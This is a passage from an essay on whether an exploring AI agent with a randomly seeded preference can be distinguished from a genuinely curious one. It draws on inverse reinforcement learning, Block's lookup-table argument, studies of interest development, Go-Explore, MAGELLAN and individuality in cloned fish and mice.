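The reply is good, but it makes the third door less useful as a test. If one in a hundred apparently useless facts later proves to be worth 2, an agent should pay up to 0.02 to see the ball, even if it has no use for balls and isn't curious about them. A small payment could therefore come from curiosity or from a policy of gathering facts in case they prove useful. An agent following that policy should pay less once long experience has shown that the colours of balls never matter.

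Yudkowsky and Soares call the calculating kind of mind the most likely outcome, but not a certain one. They allow that a system rewarded for exploring during training might develop instincts, and that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. Their argument is most convincing for a mind that can accurately estimate the value of information and change its own motives. Most of the reinforcement learners in the experiments on exploration could do neither. An agent that otherwise relies on random actions may never find anything without a curiosity reward.

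### Rewards that a search selected

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that curiosity can be an end in itself for an animal and still have evolved because it was useful. They themselves think it probably did evolve for that reason.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by separating an agent's reward from its fitness, a score for success in survival and reproduction. The agent learns only from the reward. The researchers tried thousands of reward functions on the same simple learner in a grid of 36 squares and looked for the one that led to the highest average fitness.

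In their first experiment, fitness came only from eating, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Out of 3,240 reward functions, all those that did better than the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made water so attractive that the agents kept drinking and did not eat enough.

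The second experiment tested something more like play. An agent could open two boxes placed in random corners of the grid. An opened box stayed half open for one step before opening fully, and the agent could take food from it only during that step. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life, and every closed box held food for the next 10,000. The researchers searched through 54,000 reward functions. Under the best of them, a hungry agent received −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so it learned to open boxes that had never contained anything. When the food arrived, it began eating at close to its full rate, while agents whose reward depended only on eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

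This supports the reply up to a point. The search for fitness selected a reward for opening empty boxes, so selection for lifetime usefulness can produce an agent that likes something with no use in sight. But the agent liked half-open boxes rather than finding things out, since the reward for opening a box did not fall as the agent learned how boxes work. The search could not have found anything closer to curiosity, because the candidate reward functions depended only on the state of the boxes and the agent's hunger, not on what the agent knew. The researchers had also arranged for the boxes to become useful later.

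Their method of selection was artificial too, since they scored every reward function from outside. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation without outside scoring. Its agents inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations, and they die of hunger or old age. The paper covers rewards for food and movement, so it leaves open whether the same process would produce a reward for information.

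We could learn little about an agent with a seeded preference even from a successful experiment of that kind. Singh and colleagues chose one reward function out of 54,000 because of what it achieved, whereas a seeded preference is chosen at random. An agent given a preference for half-open boxes will keep opening boxes whether or not food ever comes, and one given a preference for closed boxes will leave them shut. Unless the list of possible preferences includes one for finding things out, the agent will seek knowledge only as far as it is useful for its random goal.

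## When two kinds of exploration cannot be told apart

An agent with a seeded preference could resemble a curious agent by leaving the same finite log, behaving the same in every test an observer could run, or having the same mechanism. These distinctions also apply to two pupils who hand in the same ten correct sums. Their records are identical, but one of them may have copied. If both would give the same answers to any other sums the teacher could set, no test can separate them, though one may be working the sums out while the other has memorised a very large book of answers.

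### Some reward fits every log

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a basic difficulty they call degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For any policy, one such function gives the agent 1 whenever it follows the policy and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that always follows the policy has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No agent can do better, because 1 is the most it can receive at any step.

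The same method works on the log of a curious agent. Suppose the puzzle is in room 12, and the agent walks there, presses buttons for forty steps and walks on. A programmer could write a reward of 1 for each action that matches the log at that step. The reward would have to depend on the step number as well as the room, since the agent first stays in room 12 and later leaves. An agent with this reward would produce an identical log without learning anything about the lights.

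A constant reward also fits the agent's behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such rewards trivial. They are useless as explanations because they are compatible with anything the agent might have done.

A longer log would not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of an agent's best policy does not determine its reward, because the agent's behaviour depends on both the reward it gets now and the reward it expects later. An agent that walks from room 1 to room 20 may like only room 20 or may like each room slightly more than the one before.

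### How often chance supplies the pattern

A randomly drawn reward is unlikely to fit a particular log. Suppose the agent in the twenty rooms can only go left or right. A fixed policy assigns one of these moves to each room, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Suppose also that γ is 0, so the agent looks only one step ahead, and that each move in each room gets a separate random reward. Left and right are then equally likely to be better in any room, so each policy has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being optimal.

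Only two of the policies take the agent from room 1 to room 20, because it has to go right in each of the first nineteen rooms and its move in the last room makes no difference. Under every other policy, the agent goes right until it reaches a room where it prefers left, then moves back and forth between that room and the previous one forever. If that room is room 1, as it is under half the policies, the agent stays there, bumping against the wall. Averaged over all the policies, it sees about two rooms, fewer than an agent that tosses a coin for each of nineteen moves.

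The result is very different when the agent looks further ahead. Suppose it can also stay where it is, and each room has a random reward that is fixed for the agent's lifetime. There are now 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion. But if the agent has a map of the building and weights distant rewards almost as heavily as near ones, it always walks straight to the room with the highest reward and stays there, so only twenty of those policies ever occur. If that room is room 20, someone who stopped watching when the agent arrived might be impressed, but in none of the twenty policies does the agent work at the puzzle for forty steps and then leave.

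### Judging players from a recording

Real onlookers watch behaviour rather than compare logs step by step. In *Cautious Curiosity*, Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023) asked 100 people to watch fifteen one-minute videos of *Super Mario Bros.* and rate from 0 to 10 how human each player seemed. Some players were people, and others were learning agents that all received the game's own rewards. One agent, A3C, had no curiosity reward. A second had an added reward for surprise from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and a third, Cautious Curiosity, had an added reward that rises with prediction error up to a threshold and falls beyond it.

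| Player | Median ratings of its three videos | Time used | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7, 7, 7 | 96 | 3.67 |
| Cautious Curiosity | 7, 7, 7 | 65 | 4 |
| A3C | 5, 6, 7 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 5, 6, 4.5 | 58.3 | 1 |
| Random actions | 3, 4, 3 | Did not finish | – |

The ratings did not differ significantly between A3C and either of the curious agents, so these judges could not reliably tell a curious agent from one without curiosity. They were not asked to, and the reasons they gave had little to do with curiosity. Mistakes came up in 44% of their comments on why a player seemed human, and speed and fast reactions came up in 37% of their comments on why one seemed artificial. The comments closest to the subject of curiosity were 39 that said a player ignored things in the game, such as coins and mushrooms.

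Zhou and colleagues trained the agents on a single level. When they tried the Cautious Curiosity agent on three others, it ran into obstacles and enemies and died at the start, though nothing in a minute of video from the first level had suggested it would.

### Artificial explorers beside people

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) used measurements instead of judges. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and in Minecraft, and shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They measured an agent's similarity to human players by dividing the number of distinct reduced images that both had seen by the number that either had seen.

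Across 26 pairings of agent and game, similarity to human behavior correlated at 0.89 with the variety of images an agent saw, 0.79 with the information it gained about how the game works, 0.67 with the game's own reward, and 0.66 with the agent's influence over what it saw. Matusch and colleagues concluded that designers who want human-like agents may do better with intrinsic rewards than with ordinary tasks.

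These correlations compare the agents with one another, and none of the agents was much like a person. The highest similarity was about 0.035, in Breakout. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that acted at random scored 0.0069, slightly higher than an agent rewarded only by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which scored 0.0063. The scores are low partly because each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game, compared with about 250,000 for the people. An agent that saw everything the people saw would still score badly if it also saw much more. The measure also ignores order, so a player who wandered through the rooms could get the same score as one who searched them systematically.

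In *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020), children went through a simulated maze twice, first with instructions to explore freely and then to find a sweet. The researchers compared the children's choices with depth-first search, which follows each new path to a dead end and then goes back to the last turning it has not tried. The choices matched depth-first search 89.61% of the time when the children explored freely and 96.04% of the time when they had a goal. That is a difference of about one choice in twenty, so it would seldom be possible to tell from a short log which instruction a child had received. Some of the difference may also come from familiarity, because the maze had the same layout both times.

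Depth-first search has no desires, yet it made the same choice as freely exploring children nine times out of ten. This makes it hard to recognise curiosity by the route an explorer takes. Kosoy and colleagues expected most learning agents to search less systematically than this, but their preliminary results covered only the children.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They gave 24 adults and 26 children up to twenty minutes in Crafter, a game like Minecraft, with no stated aim and no visible score. They also trained agents for a million steps each, rewarding some for novelty and others for variety. Adults did better than both kinds of agent on all five measures of exploration, which covered how much of the map a player visited and how many of the game's achievements they reached. The agents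 needed more than 100 times as many actions as people to reach a similar level.

One measure in this study, the information a player gains, depends on what the player has already tried. Trying an action *N* times in a given situation yields log(1 + *N*) in total, so the first attempt adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10. People gained more information per action than any of the agents throughout. But the people who gained more did not reliably get further in the game, possibly because trying many actions that do nothing also counts as gaining information. People who reached a wider variety of situations and had more influence over the game tended to get further.

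An onlooker could therefore pick out the people in Crafter by their efficiency. That efficiency is weak evidence about curiosity, because 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft. The players' remarks to themselves may be more revealing. One said, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die", though in the log a death planned this way would look like an accident.

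None of these three studies included an agent with a seeded preference, so we do not know how well one would have scored. A poor score would be only weak evidence that the agent was not curious, since it could be curious in a way quite unlike a person.

### Tests that change what there is to know

An observer who can interfere has a better chance of telling the two kinds of exploration apart than one who only watches. Once an agent with a fixed preference among rooms knows the building, its best action depends only on the room it is in, not on what it has found out about the lights. It may stay at the puzzle forever or never go there, but understanding the panel gives it no reason to leave. Its choice to leave could depend on that understanding only in a tie, when it gains as much by leaving as by staying. While the agent is still learning the layout, its behaviour does depend on what it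 knows, so the observer has to wait until the agent has finished looking for its favourite room.

The table lists the expected effects of four changes on agents that already know their way around. The fixed preferences here are for room numbers, not for what the rooms contain.

| Change | Lifelong favourite | Redrawn goal | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent the panel's rule before it has tried the buttons | No effect | No effect | Passes the puzzle by |
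| Change the rule once the agent has mastered it | No effect | No effect | Returns to work when it notices |
| Swap the puzzle with a bare room | Goes to the same room number | Goes to the same room numbers | Goes to the puzzle's new place |
| Run 100 agents with different seeds | They settle all over the building | They keep visiting all parts | Nearly all spend time at the puzzle |

The first two changes are the most informative because they alter only what there is to learn. The last is useful when a single agent's behaviour is hard to interpret. One agent with a favourite in room 12 could pass for an enthusiast, but only about five in a hundred will have that favourite, and the other ninety-five will show that the preferences were assigned at random. An observer could also use the test given to monkeys, which is to offer the agent an answer it cannot use.

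*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this kind of investigation. An experimenter places the same agent in several environments, observes its policy in each, and keeps only the reward functions that fit all the policies. Cao and colleagues studied agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way. They showed that an experimenter can determine such an agent's reward, up to a constant, from its best policies under two different discount factors or in two worlds with sufficiently different rules of movement.

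Changing the discount factor γ can separate two agents that behave alike. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 per step in room 20 and nothing elsewhere, while another gets the same reward there but also 0.5 per step in room 5. With γ at 0.99, both walk to room 20. Leaving room 5 delays the second agent's next reward by 14 steps, but the larger reward keeps 87% of its value over that time. With γ at 0.9, it keeps only 23%, so the second agent stays in room 5 while the first still walks to room 20. Since γ can represent how long an agent expects to last, telling both agents that their free time will soon end might have a similar effect.

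These methods assume that the reward depends on the agent's situation and action. A curious agent breaks this assumption if the description of its situation leaves out what it knows. It stays with the puzzle when it doesn't know the rule and leaves when it knows the rule, although the rooms and moves are the same. No fixed reward for rooms can explain both choices unless the agent is indifferent between them. Failing to find such a reward is therefore evidence that something else influences the agent's choices.

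### Preferences over histories

A preference over whole histories can evade these tests, because a history includes what the agent has seen and been told. Such a preference could favour pressing each button until its effect is clear and then leaving, and a random draw could in principle produce exactly that preference.

A small example shows how much luck that would take. Suppose the panel has four buttons and the agent understands each one after a single press. Its knowledge can be in 2⁴ = 16 conditions, one for each set of buttons it might understand. In each condition it has five options, because it can press any of the four buttons or leave. The generator draws a separate random reward for every option in every condition, and the agent takes the option with the highest immediate reward.

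To look curious on a first visit, the agent must press four new buttons in a row and then leave. The chance is

4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 24/3,125,

or about one in 130. An observer who sets up one panel and watches one visit will occasionally be fooled. But the observer could also tell the agent about some of the buttons beforehand, which allows it to start in any of the sixteen conditions. To look curious from every starting point, it must choose a new button in each of the fifteen conditions where one remains, and leave in the last. That happens about once in 7.4 million draws.

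Even with only four buttons, testing the agent from all its possible starting points makes a lucky match more than 50,000 times rarer. This figure assumes independent draws. If the generator drew from a short list of preferences that included "likes finding things out", it would produce a curious-looking agent far more often, but the curiosity would have come from the programmer who wrote the list.

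### The machine with an answer for everything

An agent that passed every test might still work in a way that nobody would call curious. Ned Block (1981) made the corresponding argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that anyone could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It repeats this with the judge's answer. The machine would converse sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies.

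A similar table could list every sequence of observations an agent might make in the twenty rooms, and what a curious agent would do next. An agent that followed the table would skip a puzzle whose rule it had been told and return to one whose rule had changed. But it would never predict the lights or find that it had been wrong about them. A random preference over histories that passed every test would amount to the same table, filled in by chance instead of by programmers.

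The obvious objection to such a table is its size. If each step could bring just two observations, the agent would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, for its hundredth step alone. For conversation, Block considers a figure of roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His answer is fair as a reply to that claim, but it gives an experimenter little reason to worry. If an agent of ordinary size responds well to many tests that its makers did not foresee, a table is a very poor explanation of its behavior.

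Another objection is that the judge could let the test run past the hour. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

He claims only that some ways of producing seemingly intelligent behaviour rule out intelligence. If Martians behaved like us but psychologists found that they processed information differently, he thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. An agent could therefore be curious even if it explored quite unlike a child, but not if it merely looked up a curious agent's next move.

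### What a functionalist can say

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. They can agree with Block about the table and still allow for curious machines. On their view, curiosity might be a state that arises when a creature lacks an answer, directs its search for one, and fades when it finds one. The table only stores the actions that would follow from such a state. An agent rewarded for learning progress has a simple version of the state, because its record of its errors keeps it at the puzzle while they are falling and leads it to move on when they stop. A fixed preference for room 12 does not play this role, however long it keeps the agent there.

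Block also doubts functionalism. He describes a body that looks and acts like a person but is run by a network of tiny people, who reproduce the causal roles of a person's mental states. Some functionalists reply that they would still consider a friend intelligent if they discovered he worked this way, because hidden differences that never affect behaviour do not matter. The lookup machine is a counterexample to that principle, but it does not show that the right causal roles are insufficient for intelligence, because the machine lacks them.

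This dispute matters less to someone who can read the agent's program than to someone who has only a log of its behaviour. The programmer of a reinforcement learner can check whether its reward depends on what it has learned, but an experimenter cannot look up a monkey's reward function. A language model has no line of code to check either, so researchers have to infer its dispositions from its behaviour and from its weights and activations.

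### Whether curiosity must be felt

Some researchers regard curiosity as a feeling, so for them the right causes and effects may not be enough to make a machine curious. Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, place it among the feelings people have about their own thinking. Psyche's *How 'feelings about thinking' help us navigate our world* describes these as usually mild and sometimes in the background, but still feelings, like anger and sadness.

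Goupil and Proust argue that a creature becomes curious when it evaluates its own need for information and predicts how likely it is to learn something significant by exploring nearby. They argue that this account fits the evidence better than treating curiosity as a basic questioning attitude. They also think young children and other animals can monitor their own knowledge this way without having concepts for it, so the account does not restrict curiosity to adults who can describe what they feel.

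A machine can make rough versions of both assessments from its record of prediction errors. If the feeling is a signal that draws the agent towards some gaps in its knowledge, a reward for learning progress has much of the same effect. A seeded preference for a room does not, because it involves no assessment of what the agent knows.

If curiosity also requires subjective experience, neither agent's behaviour can show that it is curious. Reading the agents' programs would not settle the question either without a theory of which mechanisms give rise to experience. The same uncertainty applies, to a lesser degree, to a rat in a maze.

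## What a lasting interest is and whether exploring agents form one

An interest is a lasting tendency to return to one subject and go deeper into it after the novelty has gone. A person can be curious about many things in a day without having an interest in any of them. When a train stops in a field, for example, the passengers want to know why, but most of them forget about it once the train moves off. Similarly, an agent could pass every test for curiosity without ever forming an interest.

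### How interests develop in people

*The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) divides the growth of an interest into four phases. Something new or surprising can set off the first, triggered situational interest, in almost anyone. For example, a girl might find a large moth on the bathroom wall and stare at it. If a neighbour with a moth trap then lets her look through the catch every Saturday, she may enter the second phase, maintained situational interest, in which her interest lasts through repeated contact and she begins to feel that moths matter to her. In the third, emerging individual interest, she borrows books and asks questions that nobody suggested. In the fourth, well-developed individual interest, she keeps going back to moths for years.

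Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, describe how the need for help changes as an interest develops. Early on, other people often have to provide the surprise and then the repeated opportunities. An emerging interest can still falter when the subject gets difficult, as the girl's might when she meets two species that look the same. By the last phase, difficulty is often part of what makes the subject attractive.

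An interest can last without being active all the time. Yan and colleagues describe a well-developed interest as a potential to re-engage, which still needs a trigger, such as news about the subject. Hidi and Renninger (2026), in a later article also called *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, add that fluctuations are normal. If the girl pays no attention to moths for a month, that is therefore weak evidence that she has lost interest.

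The model is popular, but *Interest development* (2017) says it has only limited empirical support. The paper tests one of the model's assumptions in two studies of primary school science pupils, the first with 187 pupils. It reports that arousing situational interest affects how individual interest grows. This supports one step in the model, but interest in a school subject is very different from a hobby that lasts thirty years.

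The early phases of interest look much like curiosity. *Behind the times*, a history of research on problem-based learning, describes how Rotgans and Schmidt measured students' situational interest several times as they worked on a problem. Interest rose when the students first met the problem and fell as they learned more about it. If all interest followed only this pattern, it would always end as the passengers' curiosity about the train did.

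Yan and colleagues suggest why some interests last. Curiosity about a particular gap in knowledge fades once a person has filled it, but someone who knows a subject well notices gaps that a beginner would miss. The girl can't wonder why a moth has appeared two weeks early until she knows when it usually appears. Each answer makes more questions possible, so an interest can outlast any one bout of curiosity.

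A general liking for thinking may help an interest to start. *Need for Cognition Predicts Academic Interest Development*, which followed secondary school students over time, reports that this liking predicted the growth of academic interests, but not the other way around. A general liking for thinking doesn't explain why one student takes up chemistry and another history. In a machine, a random draw could determine which subject it takes up.

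### Four marks of an interest

People can keep returning to the same place without being interested in it. A man who drinks his coffee at the same window every morning has a habit, and a woman who keeps going back to check that she has locked the front door may have an obsession. Both return at least as reliably as the girl with the moths, but neither learns much by returning, and the woman would probably rather stop.

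An onlooker can look for four marks that distinguish an interest from these. One is that the agent returns to it after an interruption. In the building of twenty rooms, the onlooker could lock the puzzle room for a day while the agent does other things, then see whether it goes back when the door opens. An agent that carries on with whatever is nearest lacks this mark.

Another is growing depth, meaning that later visits include things the agent could not have done without the earlier ones. At the panel of lights, it might press single buttons at first, then pairs, then long sequences whose result it has already predicted. One way to check is to shuffle the visits in the log. If nobody could put them back in order, as with the coffee drinker's mornings, there was no growing depth.

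An agent with an interest also chooses that subject over others that are equally novel. An agent may stay with the lights only because the other rooms are bare. To test this, the onlooker could offer it a new panel of lights and a rack of bells that ring by their own rule, both equally unfamiliar and equally easy to learn. An agent interested in lights should usually choose the panel.

The final sign of a lasting interest is that it persists after the novelty has gone. If an agent gets a bonus of 1/√*n* for its *n*th visit to a room, the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so an agent that still works hard there must have some other reason.

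An onlooker needs to see all four in the same agent, since a habit has at least two of them. Even then, some obsessions would also have all four. A man who neglects his job and his children to study chess openings returns to chess, persists at it, prefers it to other games and gets deeper into it. We call this an obsession because he can't stop when it harms him, and an onlooker couldn't learn that from a log of his chess.

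### Why a single reward is not enough

A reward for learning progress leads an agent to explore an activity in depth but gives it no lasting preference for that kind of activity. The Playground robot, for instance, left each activity once it had mastered it. If someone had offered such a robot two new toys that were equally easy to learn, its reward would not have favoured the one that resembled an old favourite.

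A fixed random preference has the opposite fault. An agent that always prefers the puzzle room goes back after every interruption, but it has no reason to learn the rule behind the lights, so an observer couldn't tell its early visits from its later ones.

A designer might try to solve this by giving each agent its own taste for novelty. Suppose a room's novelty on the agent's *n*th visit is 1/√*n*, and the agent's reward is highest when novelty is closest to a level drawn at random. An agent with a preferred level of 0.9 prefers rooms it has hardly seen. One with a preferred level of 0.3 gets the most reward from a room on about the eleventh visit, when the room is fairly familiar, and gradually less after that. An onlooker might well call the first agent restless and the second settled, but they differ in temperament rather than interests, because the second would settle on lights as readily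 as on bells.

### Losing track of an unfinished subject

Curiosity rewards can also lead an agent to abandon a subject before finishing with it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, point out that the agent nearly always uses up such a reward by exploring. They call one result detachment, which *First return, then explore* (2020) defines as losing track of interesting areas to explore from.

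In one example, an agent starts every episode between two mazes. By chance it goes west first and learns its way through half of the western maze. Then a few random actions take it east, where everything is new, and it stays until it has explored that whole maze. Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has used up the reward along the path that leads there and has probably forgotten what lay at the end.

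Forgetting is essential to this. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unclaimed reward of 1 fifty steps away is still worth about 0.61 at the start, so an agent that remembered it would have good reason to go back, even along a path that no longer offered any reward. But neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* explains that agents have difficulty keeping an accurate estimate of the value of a distant place they no longer visit.

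An agent that does remember may still fail to get there. Its own random actions can throw it off a long and exact route, which Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment. If each action has a 1% chance of going wrong, it will complete a 300-step route without a mistake only about one time in twenty.

Slowly restoring the used-up rewards would not solve the problem, because the agent could go through the same cycle again. Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of places that differ in some interesting way, and records how to reach each one. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without taking random actions, and only then explores. It is more likely to pick places that it has seldom visited or that have recently led to something new, but it can pick any place in the archive. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored an average of 43,763 without special knowledge of the game, when the best methods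 based on curiosity rewards averaged around 11,500.

Part of this success came from training in a version of the game without randomness, where a program can restore an earlier position, which is much easier than finding the way back to it. The archive does let the program return to exploration that was interrupted, which curiosity rewards do not. But Go-Explore returns to unfinished exploration of every kind. The paper compares exploring a house to turning on the lights in one room, then in the rooms next to it, until the whole house is lit, whereas someone with a lasting interest would stay in the room that interested them.

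### Agents that choose their own goals

*Autotelic* agents come closer to having subjects of their own. *MAGELLAN* takes the term from Cédric Colas and colleagues, who use it for learners that represent, invent, select and solve their own goals. The agent in *MAGELLAN* does only some of this, because it selects its goals from a list the researchers supply. It acts in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick things up, grow plants, and raise animals that eat plants or other animals.

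Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something necessary, such as water for the plants. Only about 25 involved growing a carnivore, so an agent that picked goals at random would try one about once in a thousand attempts. The *MAGELLAN* agent chose goals using estimates of its own progress, and within 500,000 attempts it reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. No other method in the comparison did so unless people had sorted the goals into groups for it.

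The agent measures progress as the absolute difference between its current estimated success rate and an earlier estimate, so getting worse counts as much as getting better. If its success with plants rises from 0.5 to 0.7, plants have a value of 0.2. If it later neglects them and its success falls from 0.9 to 0.7, their value is again 0.2, and it will probably go back to practise. People do something similar when they take up the piano again after finding that they can no longer play a piece they knew.

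The *MAGELLAN* agent also groups goals by meaning. At several points, the researchers replaced every goal with one it had never seen. When this happened while the agent was making rapid progress with carnivores, it recognised the new carnivore goals as similar and carried on with them. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal had to start again from scratch. The *MAGELLAN* agent was therefore attached to a subject and not just to particular tasks, at least for as long as its progress lasted. It had no advantage over the other agent if the goals were replaced while it was making no progress on anything.

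The agent has no taste for any particular category. Its only reason to prefer animals to plants was that it was improving faster with them, and by the end it had mastered both. The average success rate over eight runs with different random seeds was high in every category, so it is unlikely that one run specialised in lions and another in plants.

People who explore freely seem to fall somewhere between this and a real interest. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* found that many people who chose their own activities mastered two or more of them, and that they reported more interest in the ones they spent more time on. People given external instructions more often reached higher achievements, which fits Hidi and Renninger's view that a new interest needs support.

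### A random taste multiplied by progress

The two faults described above suggest a combined design. The following is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has reported. A random number generator gives each subject a fixed weight, *w*, before the agent starts, and the agent's reward for a session on that subject is

*r* = *w* × learning progress

Suppose the building now has a room of bells as well as the panel of lights, and the agent weights lights at 0.9 and bells at 0.3. Because the weight for lights is three times the weight for bells, the agent leaves the lights only when its progress there falls below a third of the progress it could make with the bells. Suppose also that the two subjects are equally difficult, that progress on each falls by a quarter with every session, and that the agent can estimate its next gain correctly.

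| Session on that subject | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| Reward if it is lights | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 0.068 |
| Reward if it is bells | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

The agent spends four sessions on the lights. A fifth would bring 0.068, while a session on the bells would bring 0.072, so it switches to the bells. Another session on the bells would bring only 0.054, so it returns to the lights. If someone locks the puzzle room for a day, the agent will come back when the door opens, as long as it still has its records. An agent with the opposite weights would start with the bells, so the two agents would look like individuals with different interests.

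Multiplying the weight by progress, rather than adding the two, keeps the agent from getting stuck in the room with the random screen. That room offers no progress, so even a weight of 0.9 gives a reward of zero there. If the two were added, the agent would earn 0.9 at the screen forever, while a promising first session on the bells would earn 0.54, so it would never leave.

After those four sessions on the lights, the agent alternates between the two subjects, so over a hundred sessions it spends 52 on lights and 48 on bells. When progress shrinks by a fixed proportion each time, a threefold preference gives the lights only a head start. If progress shrinks more slowly, for example if it is 0.24/*k* on the *k*th session, the agent keeps to a ratio of three to one and spends about 75 of the hundred sessions on lights. Whether a preference becomes a lasting interest therefore depends heavily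 on the subject, which has to keep providing new things to learn. The panel of lights would not do so for long, because it has a single fixed rule.

The strength of an agent's interests also depends on how the generator draws the weights. If it draws two weights uniformly between 0 and 1, one agent in three will have one weight at least three times the other. If it draws twenty, the second-highest weight will on average be 95% of the highest. Such an agent would neglect the subjects with the lowest weights but drift among those with the highest as if it had no favourite. To get agents with strong interests in a world of many subjects, a designer would need a generator that gives a few subjects a high weight and the rest a low one.

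In Hidi and Renninger's model, a subject comes to matter more to a person as they engage with it. Even a well-chosen fixed weight leaves this out. The girl did not start with a weight of 0.9 for moths. A designer could imitate this growth by raising the weight a little after every successful session, so that a slight preference, or none at all, might become a strong one. Biologists have studied whether something similar happens in animals.

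### Animals that start out alike

The review *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* describes an experiment in which forty genetically identical mice lived together in a complex enclosure for months. They came to differ markedly in how much they explored and how widely they ranged. The mice that ranged more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar result for genetically identical mice in an enclosure called Souris City, which gradually diverged in how much time they spent in particular compartments and how much they spent alone.

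One explanation is feedback. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that behaviour changes the brain, which in turn changes behaviour, so small initial differences grow. A mouse that happens to go a little further on its first day would get more practice at exploring, which might make it go further the next day.

A bag of coloured slips shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent starts with one red slip for lights and one blue slip for bells. Each day it draws a slip at random, spends the day on that subject, and puts the slip back with another of the same colour. On the first day the two subjects are equally likely, and on the second the one it has already tried is twice as likely as the other. In the long run the share of days it spends on each subject settles near a fixed value, and every possible split is equally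 likely. One agent in five will end up giving more than 90% of its days to one subject, although all started with identical bags.

These agents have lasting differences that began by chance, but they learn nothing about lights or bells, so the differences are closer to habits than interests. The same doubt applies to the mice. A mouse that always covers more ground than its neighbours behaves consistently, but nobody has shown that it explores any one thing in greater depth.

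The mice lived in groups, where one animal's behaviour could push another into a different role. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) removed that influence in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*. They used the Amazon molly, a fish whose young are clones of their mother. They separated some of the young at birth with a sponge that let water through but blocked the view, and kept others in a group for their first 7 or 28 days. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

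The isolated fish had the same genes and nearly identical surroundings, yet consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in their behaviour. Time spent in company made no detectable difference. Bierbach and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the individual differences, including chance events during development and tiny differences in temperature, smell or food that later experience might have amplified.

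More recently, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Born This Way* that something other than genes gives rise to individuality before birth. They filmed 107 cloned mollies for twelve hours a day over their first four weeks. Half of the tanks shared water with a predatory fish. Its smell changed the young mollies' average behaviour but not how much they differed from one another. Which mother a fish had strongly affected its swimming speed but not how much time it spent near shelter, so different traits probably have different origins. An earlier study, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, also reports that individuals are born different, though their behaviour can keep changing throughout life.

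The fish are the closest natural counterpart to a seeded preference, since each animal gets a lasting tendency of its own from something nobody chose. That tendency can survive a stressful environment. But the experiments measured speed, distance and use of shelter, so they don't show whether an arbitrary start also leads an animal to keep learning about one thing.

### Liking what one happened to choose

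In people, an arbitrary choice can create a preference. This is hard to demonstrate because someone who picks one of two toys probably already liked it slightly better, and a higher rating afterwards may only reflect that. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes how Egan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They had four-year-old children choose objects without knowing what they were, and let capuchin monkeys believe they had chosen an object that the experimenter had assigned at random. The review calls this solution elegant but says other flaws make the findings hard to interpret.

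*I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports the effect in adults, who came to prefer faces they had chosen arbitrarily. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 20 people to make the same kind of blind choice, but to pick the faces they did *not* prefer. Their ratings of the chosen and unchosen faces stayed the same. Picking something is therefore not enough to change how much a person likes it, and it seems to matter that the person sees the choice as expressing what they like.

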